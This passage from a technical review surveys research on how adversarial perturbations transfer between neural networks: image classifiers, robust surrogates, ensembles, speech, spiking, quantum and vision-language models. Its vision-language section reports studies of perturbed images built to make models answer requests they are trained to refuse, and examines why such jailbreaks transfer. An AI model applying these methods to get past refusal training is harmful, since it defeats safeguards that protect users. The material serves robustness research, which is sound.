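All these networks learned from labels. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks trained without labels. They compared supervised training with contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion training. In contrastive learning, a network learns to produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same picture and different activations for other pictures. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion training, it learns to remove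 noise.

They made their non-robust images with another of Ilyas and colleagues' methods. They changed an unrelated image, within an l2 limit of 0.5, until its activations in a supervised network resembled those of a chosen training image, then gave it the training image's label. They trained a network on these images under each objective and fitted a linear classifier to its activations. They then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on natural images.

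On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, this ratio was 64.5% for supervised training but only 14.1% for diffusion training. For pictures made in the same way with a *robust* network, the ratios were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for one training objective. However, they did not limit the changes to the robust pictures, so these pictures could show recognisable objects. The higher ratios could therefore come from the size of the changes as well as the kind of feature.

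The researchers also found that perturbations transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, including a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when both were ResNets. They concluded that the training objective influences transfer much more than architecture does.

Two details limit that conclusion. The masked-image network was a small vision transformer and the diffusion network was a U-Net, so both differed from the supervised networks in design as well as objective. Both also add randomness when they run, which can mask their gradients and make the networks poor surrogates. The comparison between the contrastive and supervised ResNets is the cleanest because it avoids both problems.

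Another experiment in the paper shows how easily a difference between attacks can look like a difference between networks. Li and colleagues attacked one network at a time, raising either its contrastive loss or its classification loss, and found that raising one had little effect on the other. Both losses came from the same network, so the poor transfer between them can't be evidence of different features. Small changes to the contrastive attack also made it much more effective at causing classification errors:

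| What the attack raised | Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 78.51% |
| Full contrastive loss | 70.31% |
| Contrastive loss without random picture changes or the extra output layers | 59.76% |
| Distance between the activations before and after the perturbation | 33.20% |
| Classification loss | 0.78% |

The researchers also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels. Features from the contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy in contrastive training and 18.71% in supervised training, which supports their claim that non-robust features are specific to an objective. Features from the masked-image network gave 22.19% in masked-image training and 21.65% in contrastive training. This second result is weak evidence for or against the claim, because the features were barely useful even for the objective they came from.

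The two papers' results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks that learn the same non-robust features, and Li and colleagues found that the training objective influences which of these features a network learns. The two groups disagree about whether a pattern that helps under only one objective counts as a real feature, but an attacker can use the pattern either way if both networks rely on it.

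Li and colleagues' other main result is a more serious problem for the earlier account. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on robust pictures produces a robust network. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and an l-infinity limit of 4/255, the network's accuracy fell to 12.37%. Removing non-robust features from the training pictures therefore doesn't reliably prevent fragility, and some of it must come from the way networks learn.

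In the survey by Hwang and colleagues, changing a ResNet-50's training regime, in some cases to one without labels, cut transfer sharply but did not eliminate it. This result fits a moderate version of the claim about training objectives.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training changes features more directly, because a network trained this way loses accuracy if it relies on patterns that small perturbations can reverse. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) varied the adversarial training of ResNet-50 surrogates, using l2 limits from 0 to 5, and left the victims unchanged. They computed a targeted perturbation for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255, and counted how often each victim predicted the target class.

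| Surrogate's training limit (l2) | Xception | ResNet-50 V2 | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 45.9% | 15.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.2% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 68.9% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A perturbation at the limit of 0.1, spread evenly over a picture, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Yet adversarial training with this limit raised targeted transfer to every victim, and the rate for the vision transformer rose more than eightfold. The best limit was about 0.1 for convolutional victims and higher for some of the transformers. Transfer declined with much more adversarial training.

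This is strong evidence against treating low transfer from ordinary surrogates as a sign that networks respond differently. The transformer was the same network throughout, and one could easily have concluded from the 3.9% rate that it shares almost nothing with convolutional networks. Even the ResNet-50 V2, a close relative of the surrogate, seemed resistant until the researchers changed how they trained the surrogate.

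The result for CLIP also counts against a strict version of Li and colleagues' conclusion. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, not to predict ImageNet labels, but perturbations made with a supervised surrogate led it to choose one particular wrong class in more than a quarter of cases. Springer and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large as the 4/255 that Li and colleagues used in their attacks on the training objectives, which may explain part of the difference.

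The choice of attack also had a large effect. With an ordinary surrogate, attacks using a standard classification loss misled Xception 10.4% of the time. The loss used in the table, which simply raises the chosen class's score, increased that to 45.9%.

### Do slightly robust networks share more features?

Springer and colleagues proposed that a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network, even though two ordinary networks may share few with each other. To test this, they tried to transfer a whole pattern of activations instead of a class. For each of 9,900 pairs of unrelated pictures, they changed one picture until the surrogate's activations in its last layer before the output resembled those for the other. They then measured the cosine between the victim's activations for the changed picture and for the other picture.

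For Xception, the average cosine was 0.46 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.59 with a training limit of 0.1 and 0.40 with a limit of 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.07 to about 0.21 and then fell to 0.09. The researchers suggest that a network given strong adversarial training doesn't use many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so perturbations computed on that network no longer change those features.

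The pattern fits this proposal, but the absolute values are harder to interpret. CLIP's cosine was already 0.53 with the ordinary surrogate, even though that surrogate almost never made CLIP predict the chosen class, so CLIP's activations may be fairly similar for any two pictures. The highest value for ViT, 0.21, is far below the 1 that a perfect copy of the activation pattern would give. Every surrogate was a ResNet-50, so the claim that ordinary networks need not share features with each other rests on transfer from a single ordinary architecture. In a repeat on CIFAR-10, a little robustness again helped, but less.

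The improvement could also come from smoothness, which Zhang and colleagues linked to adversarial training in 2023. Smoothness could make the search for perturbations more effective even if the surrogate has learned no new features, though the victim must still have the weakness that the search finds.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, made surrogates smoother without adversarial training. They strengthened simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit data with simple functions, in two CLIP networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101. They did this by replacing the networks' ReLU units with a rounded version, and then fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 surrogate with the most rounding was 2.39 times as sensitive to low frequencies as to high ones, up from 1.59 times for the original.

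Smoothing the surrogate improved transfer only slightly. With perturbations limited to 0.03, the ResNet-101's accuracy under a multi-step attack from the ResNet-50 fell from 55.30% with the original surrogate to 53.54% with the smoothest. When the ResNet-101 was the surrogate, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 53.85% to 52.75%, but attacks from a mildly smoothed surrogate transferred less well than those from the original. Each figure comes from 5,000 pictures, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the researchers don't report repeated training runs, so the gain may be partly chance.

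Smoothing of this kind doesn't reproduce the large effect that Springer and colleagues found, although the two experiments used different data, attacks and victims. Chang and colleagues shifted a surrogate's sensitivity well towards low frequencies, but transfer barely changed, which adds to the doubts about the frequency explanation for poor transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

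### Do robust networks learn the same features?

If adversarial training removes many of the patterns a network could use, robust networks have fewer available and may end up alike. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) tested this using image inversion in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. Features often occur together in ordinary pictures, which can make two networks look more alike than they are. For example, a network that recognises dogs by their ears and one that recognises them by their fur will respond similarly to most photographs of dogs.

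Inversion separates such features. The researchers start with a picture from another class and change it until one network's activations match those for the dog. If that network uses only fur, the new picture gains fur but no ears. A second network that relies on ears will respond to it very differently.

With this method, Jones and colleagues found that networks of different designs were much less alike than earlier measurements suggested, but that robust networks were more alike. In *a better index of similarity*, a summary of the work, Jones reports that as a network becomes more robust, it becomes more similar to networks of every other architecture, however robust they are. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' idea that a slightly robust network overlaps with many ordinary ones. It fits less well with their finding that transfer to ordinary networks falls when the surrogate is very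 robust.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar result for invariances, the changes to an image that leave a network's activations almost the same. Adversarially trained ResNets and VGGs on CIFAR-10 shared many invariances despite their different architectures. Adversarially trained and ordinary networks shared fewer, even though they had learned the same task from the same images.

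*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. Networks again became more alike on inverted pictures as their robustness increased. On ordinary pictures, this happened consistently only on the full ImageNet, not on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Robust networks also agreed less often than ordinary ones about a picture's class. Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the last layer, which turns activations into class scores. When they replaced that layer in the robust ImageNet networks and trained only the new one, most pairs agreed more often than before, and even more often than ordinary networks. The layers below therefore seem to extract similar information, which the original last layers combined differently.

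An attacker has to fool the complete network, including its last layer. Robust networks that rely on similar patterns should be good surrogates for one another, but some perturbations may fail to transfer because the networks' last layers differ. The 2024 results of Djilani and colleagues are consistent with this. Even with robust surrogates, their query attack misled a robust Swin-L only about half as often as white-box attacks did.

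### Why studies of robust surrogates disagree

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how well robust surrogates transfer to ordinary victims. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than ordinary ones to both ordinary and robust victims. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found that defended surrogates were better only against defended victims and much worse against ordinary ones. Among defended surrogates, more robust ones did not consistently transfer better.

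The last finding doesn't contradict the first study, which compared robust surrogates with ordinary ones, not with each other. It is also imprecise, because Fenaux and colleagues tested only ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates. Across nine attacks, they found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten surrogates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so there could still be a moderate relationship.

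The disagreement is about ordinary victims. The table compares the average loss of accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points. The left column gives losses calculated from the accuracies that *Defense That Attacks* reports for 16 victims. The right column gives Fenaux and colleagues' averages over nine attacks, and its robust rows use a defended surrogate of median robustness.

| Surrogate and victim | Attack limit 16/255 | Attack limit 4/255 |
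|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary victim | 45.4 | 33.2 |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary victim | 51.7 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary surrogate, robust victim | 16.2 | 1.7 |
| Robust surrogate, robust victim | 51.2 | 4.2 |

Both studies found that robust surrogates produce more effective attacks on robust victims than ordinary surrogates do. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate lowered defended victims' accuracy by 4.61 points, while the best attack from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19.

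The attack limit probably explains much of the disagreement about ordinary victims. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were trained on perturbations of up to 2/255, but the attack limit was 16/255. An attacker with full access to those surrogates reduced most of them to around 10% accuracy at only 5/255, so at 16/255 it was easy to find perturbations that misled them. Fenaux and colleagues set the attack limit at 4/255, the standard limit for testing ImageNet defences. Many perturbations of that size fail to mislead even the robust surrogate, so there is much less to transfer.

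The amount of adversarial training may also matter. Springer and colleagues found that light training helps against ordinary victims but heavy training hurts. The defended surrogates came from a public collection of networks built to resist larger perturbations. Neither study tested the same surrogates at both limits, so the results don't show how much each difference contributes.

The advantage of robust surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* also depends on the victim's design. When surrogate and victim came from the same family, attacks made with the ordinary surrogate often lowered the victim's accuracy more. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, compared with 11.95% for attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The same was true within the EfficientNet and ViT families. Against an ordinary ViT-B/16, the adversarially trained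 DenseNet-121 was more effective, reducing accuracy to 34.60%, compared with 53.05% for the ordinary one. This suggests that attacks from robust surrogates exploit weaknesses that many designs share, while those from ordinary surrogates rely on weaknesses particular to the surrogate's family.

With perturbations limited to 4/255, transfer between ordinary and robust networks looks weak in both directions, as it must be if the two kinds of network respond differently. LGV is an exception among the nine attacks. With the same defended surrogate of median robustness, it lowered the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet victims by 30.8 points, nearly four times the average. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before computing the perturbations, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this undoes the adversarial training. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence about what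 the robust network had learned than about how quickly it can turn back into an ordinary one.

### Training networks to be different

Most of these experiments change one network and measure the effect on others. Some defences instead train several networks together as an ensemble and reward them for differing. The aim is to make the networks respond differently enough that a perturbation that misleads one will not mislead the rest.

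Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, rewarded differences in how the members rank the *wrong* classes. For each training picture, they removed the correct class from every member's list of predicted probabilities and scaled what remained to length 1. They then added a reward to the training objective:

α · H + β · log det(MᵀM)

The columns of M are the scaled lists, det is the determinant, H is the entropy of the members' average prediction, and α and β set the strength of the two parts. For two members whose lists have a cosine of c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 if the scaled lists are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. The lists differ if, for instance, one member gives "dog" the highest probability among the wrong classes for a picture of a cat and the other gives "truck" the highest.

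This had little effect on ordinary accuracy, and Pang and colleagues reported less transfer between members and a more robust ensemble. But the reward depends only on the members' outputs for training pictures, so it doesn't directly prevent the same small perturbation from lowering the correct class's score in every member.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested the ensemble with longer and better-tuned attacks, which removed most of its apparent robustness. This shows that the original attacks were too weak, and it casts doubt on the low transfer rates measured with similar attacks. However, they attacked the ensemble as a whole, and a perturbation that defeats the group may combine different weaknesses in different members, so the result doesn't establish how much transfer remained between individual members.

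*DVERGE* (2020), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, targets non-robust features directly. Its training step is almost the reverse of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling:

1. Take two training pictures, such as a dog and a ship.
2. Change the ship slightly until one member's activations resemble those for the dog.
3. Train the *other* members to keep calling the changed picture a ship.
4. Repeat with every member in turn as the source of the changes.

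Each member thus learns to ignore the non-robust features that the others use, but can still rely on different ones. The researchers reported much less transfer between members than in ordinary ensembles or those trained with Pang and colleagues' reward, but also some loss of ordinary accuracy. An attacker with access to the whole ensemble could still defeat it with larger perturbations, and the researchers added adversarial training to improve resistance to such attacks.

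This is close to the pattern the working test is meant to detect, because the members remain fairly accurate and keep weaknesses that they don't readily share. However, the training uses perturbations much like those in the transfer test, so a member may have learned to resist that kind in particular. A stronger test would also use slightly robust surrogates from outside the ensemble, since these revealed shared weaknesses that ordinary surrogates missed.

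The other Yang and colleagues based their TRS method on their 2021 transfer bounds. It penalises ensemble members whose input gradients point along the same line. It also penalises large gradients near each training picture, to make the members smoother. The researchers found that neither penalty was enough by itself. Because the smoothness penalty makes each member harder to mislead by any method, some of the drop in transfer may come from greater robustness rather than different weaknesses. Separating the two would require comparing transfer with the success of white-box attacks on each member at the same perturbation limit.

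## Reported failures in speech, spiking, quantum and vision-language models

Models that compute in an unusual way, or produce something other than a single label, may well respond differently to the same perturbation. Researchers have reported weak transfer between speech recognisers, between spiking and ordinary networks, from classical to quantum classifiers, and between vision-language models. Defences that clean an image before classifying it also seem to block transferred perturbations. But in much of this evidence, the low transfer rate comes from a harder goal for the attacker or a poor gradient.

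### Why speech perturbations seemed not to transfer

Speech recognisers in attack research usually cut a recording into short overlapping frames and summarise the frequencies in each one with a fixed formula called MFCC. A recurrent network then reads the frames in order, carrying information from one to the next, and assigns a letter to each. Finally, the system merges repeated letters, so "ccaatt" becomes "cat".

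According to *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), few researchers had tested whether perturbations computed from gradients transfer between audio models, and most of those tests had failed. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated the cause in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). On DeepSpeech, a full-size recogniser, targeted transfer was 0% whatever they changed, so they built a small recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings, then changed one part of the system at a time.

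| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer between copies |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCC | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a letter per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four spoken numbers instead of one | 4% |

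The system's design matters more than the fact that it processes sound. Digit images transferred at only 19% through the speech design, but at 100% between ordinary convolutional networks trained on MNIST.

The last row of the table can be explained without assuming that the recognisers use different features. If each word transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four transfer 0.42⁴ = 3.1% of the time, close to the 4% that Abdullah and colleagues measured. All the words in a 15-word sentence would transfer about two times in a million. Even if each word transferred 90% of the time, the victim would produce the attacker's whole 15-word sentence only 21% of the time. The recognisers could therefore share many features and still show a 0% transfer rate on full sentences.

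The perturbations in the failed tests may also have been too closely fitted to the surrogate, as *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests. The paper cites an earlier attack, CommanderSong, whose designers added random noise while computing the perturbation and got it to transfer to a commercial recogniser.

### Speech recognisers that do share weaknesses

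In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found that targeted perturbations transfer well between many newer speech recognisers. These recognisers use self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden parts of them, before it learns to transcribe speech.

The researchers took 85 short recordings and assigned each an unrelated target sentence. They computed perturbations on two pretrained surrogates together, in 10,000 steps, and used a third network to pick the version most likely to transfer. The perturbations had about a thousandth of the speech's power. The table shows the results on 12 other recognisers.

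| Victims | Match with the attacker's sentence | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of recordings as the surrogates | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other or additional recordings | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The match is 100% minus the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence, so partly correct sentences get partial credit. The error rates in the last column are capped at 100%.

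The four victim models in the last row hardly ever produced the attacker's words, as in the older experiments. But they got most of the actual words wrong. On clean recordings, three had error rates of only 2% to 4%, and the fourth had 22%. The working test uses untargeted perturbations because a victim can fail to produce one particular wrong answer and still share the surrogate's weaknesses.

Olivier and colleagues also trained two recognisers of the same type without pretraining. Targeted perturbations did not transfer between these and the pretrained ones in either direction. They barely transferred even between the two recognisers without pretraining, where 19% to 23% of the characters matched the target, compared with 15% to 20% for two unrelated sentences.

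The lower accuracy of the recognisers without pretraining doesn't explain the difference. A pretrained recogniser that had learned from only 10 hours of transcribed speech had a similar error rate, and larger pretrained surrogates still produced a match of about 43% on it.

The researchers' explanation is that speech contains many redundant patterns and a network needs only some of them to transcribe it. Two recognisers trained from scratch may therefore learn different patterns, whereas a network must learn most of them to predict hidden audio. The researchers did not measure how much the learned patterns overlap. If they are right, training from scratch reduces the overlap but does not remove it, since untargeted perturbations still transferred.

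Two further experiments tested the effect of the goal's difficulty separately from that of the kind of model. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tried to control the victim's top class, then its top two classes in order, and so on. As the number of classes grew, transfer fell from over 30% to about 10%, the level expected by chance, while success on the surrogate stayed above 95%. On five small speech recognisers, they tried only to add the word "But" at the start of the transcript. This transferred 18% of the time on average, although whole sentences had not transferred at all in similar earlier tests.

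Later work also shows why one surrogate is not enough. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted perturbations on four public speech models and tested them on versions of those models fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuned models are bound to share a lot with the models they came from, so this result is little evidence that the perturbations would transfer to independent recognisers.

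As a defence, they fine-tuned Whisper-medium on Polish recordings that included perturbations computed on the public version. This cut its error rate under such perturbations from 86.7% to 22.4%. But when the attacker trained a new surrogate with the same defence on other recordings, the rate rose to 57.6%. Anyone who had tested only perturbations from the public model would have overestimated how different the defended model was from it.

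### Spiking networks and their missing gradients

A unit in an ordinary network passes on a number. A spiking neuron passes on only a 1 (a spike) or a 0 at each of several time steps. It keeps a running total, V, and spikes when the total reaches a threshold, ϑ:

V[t] = αV[t−1] + Σᵢ wᵢSᵢ[t] − ϑO[t−1]

Here Sᵢ are the inputs, wᵢ their weights, O the neuron's output and α the share of the old total that remains after each step. The last term lowers the total after a spike.

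Suppose α and ϑ are both 1 and the weighted input is 0.4 at every step. The totals are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so the neuron spikes at steps 3 and 5. If the input rises to 0.45, the neuron still spikes at the same steps. Because a small change in the input often has no effect on the output, the slope of the output is zero almost everywhere. It is undefined at the threshold, where the output jumps.

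Exact input gradients would therefore be useless to an attacker. Developers solve the same problem in training by replacing the jump with a smooth curve when they compute gradients. Many curves work, and in *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) found that the success of white-box attacks depends heavily on which one the attacker uses, a standard example of gradient masking.

The researchers tested 19 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Using the best single curve they had found, they reported low transfer between spiking networks and either convolutional networks or vision transformers.

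Poor gradients could explain why perturbations from a spiking surrogate fail, but not why those from an ordinary surrogate fail against a spiking victim, since an ordinary surrogate has usable gradients. In the second case, the victim's thresholds may absorb small changes, which would make it harder to mislead by any method. Comparing transfer success with white-box success could rule this out, but only if the white-box attack is strong.

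Attacks using even the best single curve missed many weaknesses. Xu and colleagues built an attack that combines several curves, and it was three times as effective as standard white-box attacks on groups of adversarially trained spiking networks. Transfer rates measured with one curve are therefore likely to be too low. The attack can also add gradients from ordinary networks to produce one perturbation that misleads both kinds of network. On groups of spiking networks and transformers, it was up to 91.4% more effective than standard attacks. As in the XOR example, though, such a perturbation may combine two separate changes.

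A useful control would be a spiking network made by conversion. Some developers train an ordinary network, copy its weights into a spiking one and then adjust them. The two networks should have learned mostly the same features, so if transfer between them were also low, the cause would be the spikes or the gradients.

### Quantum classifiers

A quantum variational classifier stores a picture in the state of several qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. It then applies a series of adjustable operations and measures the result to get class scores. Training tunes these operations much as it tunes a neural network's weights. The state of ten qubits has 1,024 numbers, called amplitudes, enough for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

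West and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, trained simulated quantum classifiers and classical networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR and the face dataset CelebA. They reported that the quantum classifiers resist perturbations computed on classical networks and concluded that the two kinds of model learn different features.

There is a plausible reason why they might. If the designer stores the pixel values directly in the amplitudes, the state is a list ψ proportional to the picture. The operations multiply it by a matrix U, and the probability of measuring class c is

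p_c = ψ†U†P_cUψ

where † marks the conjugate transpose and P_c is a fixed matrix for the class. Each term in this expression multiplies two pixel values, so the class scores are quadratic functions of the picture, apart from its overall brightness. Tramèr and colleagues used a quadratic model for one half of their XOR pair. A deep classical network can represent far more complicated functions.

This restriction also makes it hard to match accuracy. Quadratic models do well on handwritten digits but much worse than convolutional networks on varied colour photographs. Resistance on a harder dataset would be weak evidence if the quantum classifier were much less accurate, or if small perturbations designed for it rarely misled it. Model size also matters, because a small classical network with similar limits might resist the same perturbations. A fair test would therefore include a classical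 quadratic model of equal accuracy. If that model resisted equally well, the quantum operations would not explain the resistance.

The reported result fails the working test in any case. West and colleagues found that perturbations computed on the quantum classifiers also misled classical networks. This one-way pattern resembles transfer between robust and ordinary image networks. A classical network may use the quantum classifier's features along with many others, and perturbing those others would not mislead the quantum classifier.

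### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and writes a reply. In many such models, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into the form a language model uses to represent words, and the language model writes the reply.

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for perturbed images that would make vision-language models answer requests they are trained to refuse. The images worked on the models used to compute them but transferred only between nearly identical models. Perturbations computed on eight models together transferred little better. Rando and colleagues reported similar failures that year for models that process images and text in a single network.

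Gupta and colleagues proposed that the projectors cause the transfer failure. Each model's projector represents pictures in its own way, so a perturbed picture affects the language model much like a change to its activations. The proof about rotated activations shows why such changes need not transfer between models.

They first tested the idea on text-only language models. They computed 80 lists of numbers and inserted them where the model expects word representations. Lists computed on one model had almost no effect on independently developed models with activations of the same size, but lists worked consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model, the original and 12 fine-tuned copies. The average cosine similarity between two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9 among the 13 versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

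The researchers then examined vision-language models and found that no two represented the same pictures similarly just after the projector. When they bypassed the vision encoder and projector and perturbed the numbers entering the language model, the perturbations did transfer.

These experiments show that perturbations of activations transfer when the activations are aligned, but they don't fully explain why perturbed pictures failed to transfer. A picture is an input to the whole model, and the same proof shows that input perturbations still transfer when only the internal representations differ. Unaligned projectors are therefore not enough to prevent transfer. Either the complete models respond differently to perturbed pictures, or the attacks failed to find perturbations that work on more than one model.

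The models clearly share some responses to text. Gupta and colleagues computed text perturbations on two of 16 vision-language models and tested them on the other 14 without images. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the source and target used language models from the same family. The vision encoder made little difference, as expected in tests without images.

The image attacks also had a demanding goal, because a single perturbation had to draw useful answers to many different requests. Gupta and colleagues cite several studies in which image attacks did transfer under other conditions. For example, Zhao and colleagues (2023) and Hu and colleagues (2025) aimed for particular outputs instead of one perturbation that works for every request. It is unclear which difference in method matters most, but the successes show that image perturbations can sometimes transfer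 between these models.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from an ordinary question-answering task. The attack perturbed pictures so that a model would answer simple questions about them wrongly. It was tested on four versions of LLaVA with the same projector and language model. One version had the standard CLIP vision encoder, and the other three had encoders hardened by adversarial training. The table shows the share of questions that the victim models got wrong after the attack, counting only questions that all four versions had answered correctly before it.

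| Surrogate's encoder | Victim's encoder | Limit 4/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same | 35.0% | 39.6% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.0–0.6% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.8–2.4% | 28.2–31.0% |
| Robust | The same | 12.8–13.8% | 33.2–35.8% |
| Robust | A different robust one | 6.0–11.8% | 23.8–34.8% |

With the larger limit, attacks made with a robust surrogate misled the standard model almost as often as a white-box attack did, while attacks made with the standard surrogate had almost no effect on the robust models. Image perturbations can therefore transfer well between vision-language models, but how well they transfer depends strongly on the surrogate.

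The shared projector makes the test unsuitable for checking Gupta and colleagues' explanation and probably helps transfer. The white-box attack on the standard model also looks weak, because quadrupling the limit raised its success by less than 5 points. This resembles a symptom of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list, but the small increase could also occur because a model can give an acceptable answer in words the attack did not suppress.

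### Defences that clean the picture first

A purifier is meant to remove perturbations from a picture before the picture reaches the classifier. Simple purifiers blur or compress the picture. Diffusion purifiers add random noise and then remove it with a network trained to restore natural pictures, which is intended to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

Wang and colleagues placed eight purifiers, one at a time, in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. They first attacked the classifier alone, with perturbations limited to 4/255, and then gave the perturbed images to the defended systems. The attack had almost no effect on the systems using three of the diffusion purifiers. With one of these, DiffPure, the system misclassified 6.0% of the perturbed images and 4.8% of the clean ones.

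The plain and defended systems contain the same classifier with the same weights, but they would look like models with distinct responses if we judged them by transfer alone. This is the clearest example of why the working test requires a check for preprocessing.

The researchers then computed perturbations through a different diffusion purifier, DDIM, shortened to three denoising steps to make gradients practical to compute. Because the purifier adds random noise, they averaged the gradient over five runs at each step. They never used the victim models' purifiers in the attack.

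| Victim's purifier | Error rate, attack on the classifier alone | Error rate, attack through DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

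The average for the attack through DDIM is 80.4%, or 79.5% excluding the undefended system. The purifiers themselves cause some of the errors, but they do so on only 2% to 13% of clean pictures, far too few to explain the results. In a harder test with a limit of 16/255, the attack made the defended systems output a chosen wrong class in 62% to 97% of cases.

Transfer depended heavily on the surrogate's purifier. Perturbations computed through the mean filter misled the system with DiffPure 7.4% of the time, while those computed through DDIM misled the system with the mean filter 94.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to weak purifiers leaving the attacker many patterns to use, most of which a stronger purifier removes. A perturbation that survives strong purification usually survives weak purification too.

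Every system in this experiment used the same classifier, so the high rates show that different purifiers let the same harmful patterns through. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, and the failures with the mean filter support this. But the perturbations only had to work against one set of weights, and the rates would probably be lower if each purifier were paired with an independently trained classifier.

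### Robust and ordinary networks at a small limit

The same study contains one of the closest matches to the working test, a comparison of an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one at a limit of 4/255. White-box attacks misled the ordinary network on 100% of pictures and the robust one on 32.2%, so both were fragile. A standard multi-step attack transferred from the ordinary network to the robust one on only 0.4% of pictures, and in the other direction on 5.6%. Six attacks designed to transfer better reached at most 2.2% and 6.4%, respectively.

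However, the standard attack does no better between ordinary networks. At the same limit, attacks transferred from the ordinary ResNet-50 misled an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B on 1.4% to 3.6% of pictures. The best of the six other attacks raised these rates to between 8.2% and 21.8%. A rate of 5.6% at this limit is therefore poor evidence that two networks are unusually different. A different attack could also raise that rate considerably, as the LGV result of Fenaux and colleagues showed.

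With perturbations limited to 16/255, the standard attack on a robust Swin-B misled the four ordinary networks on 68% to 96% of pictures. Perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 with the same limit misled the other ordinary networks on at most 8.8%. Wang and colleagues warn that large perturbations can damage a picture enough to cause errors in any model, but size alone doesn't explain the difference between these results. Perturbations from robust networks may alter the visible object more, which would make them effective against almost any classifier.

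The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", describes the purifiers better than the robust classifiers. At 4/255, perturbations transferred between robust classifiers of different designs on an average of 5.8% of pictures. The transfer rate was between 10% and 32% of the white-box success rate on the victim, depending on the pair. For perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 to a robust one, the figure was about 1%. Robust surrogates again did better against robust victims, but most of the weaknesses at this limit did not transfer.

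### How the candidates compare

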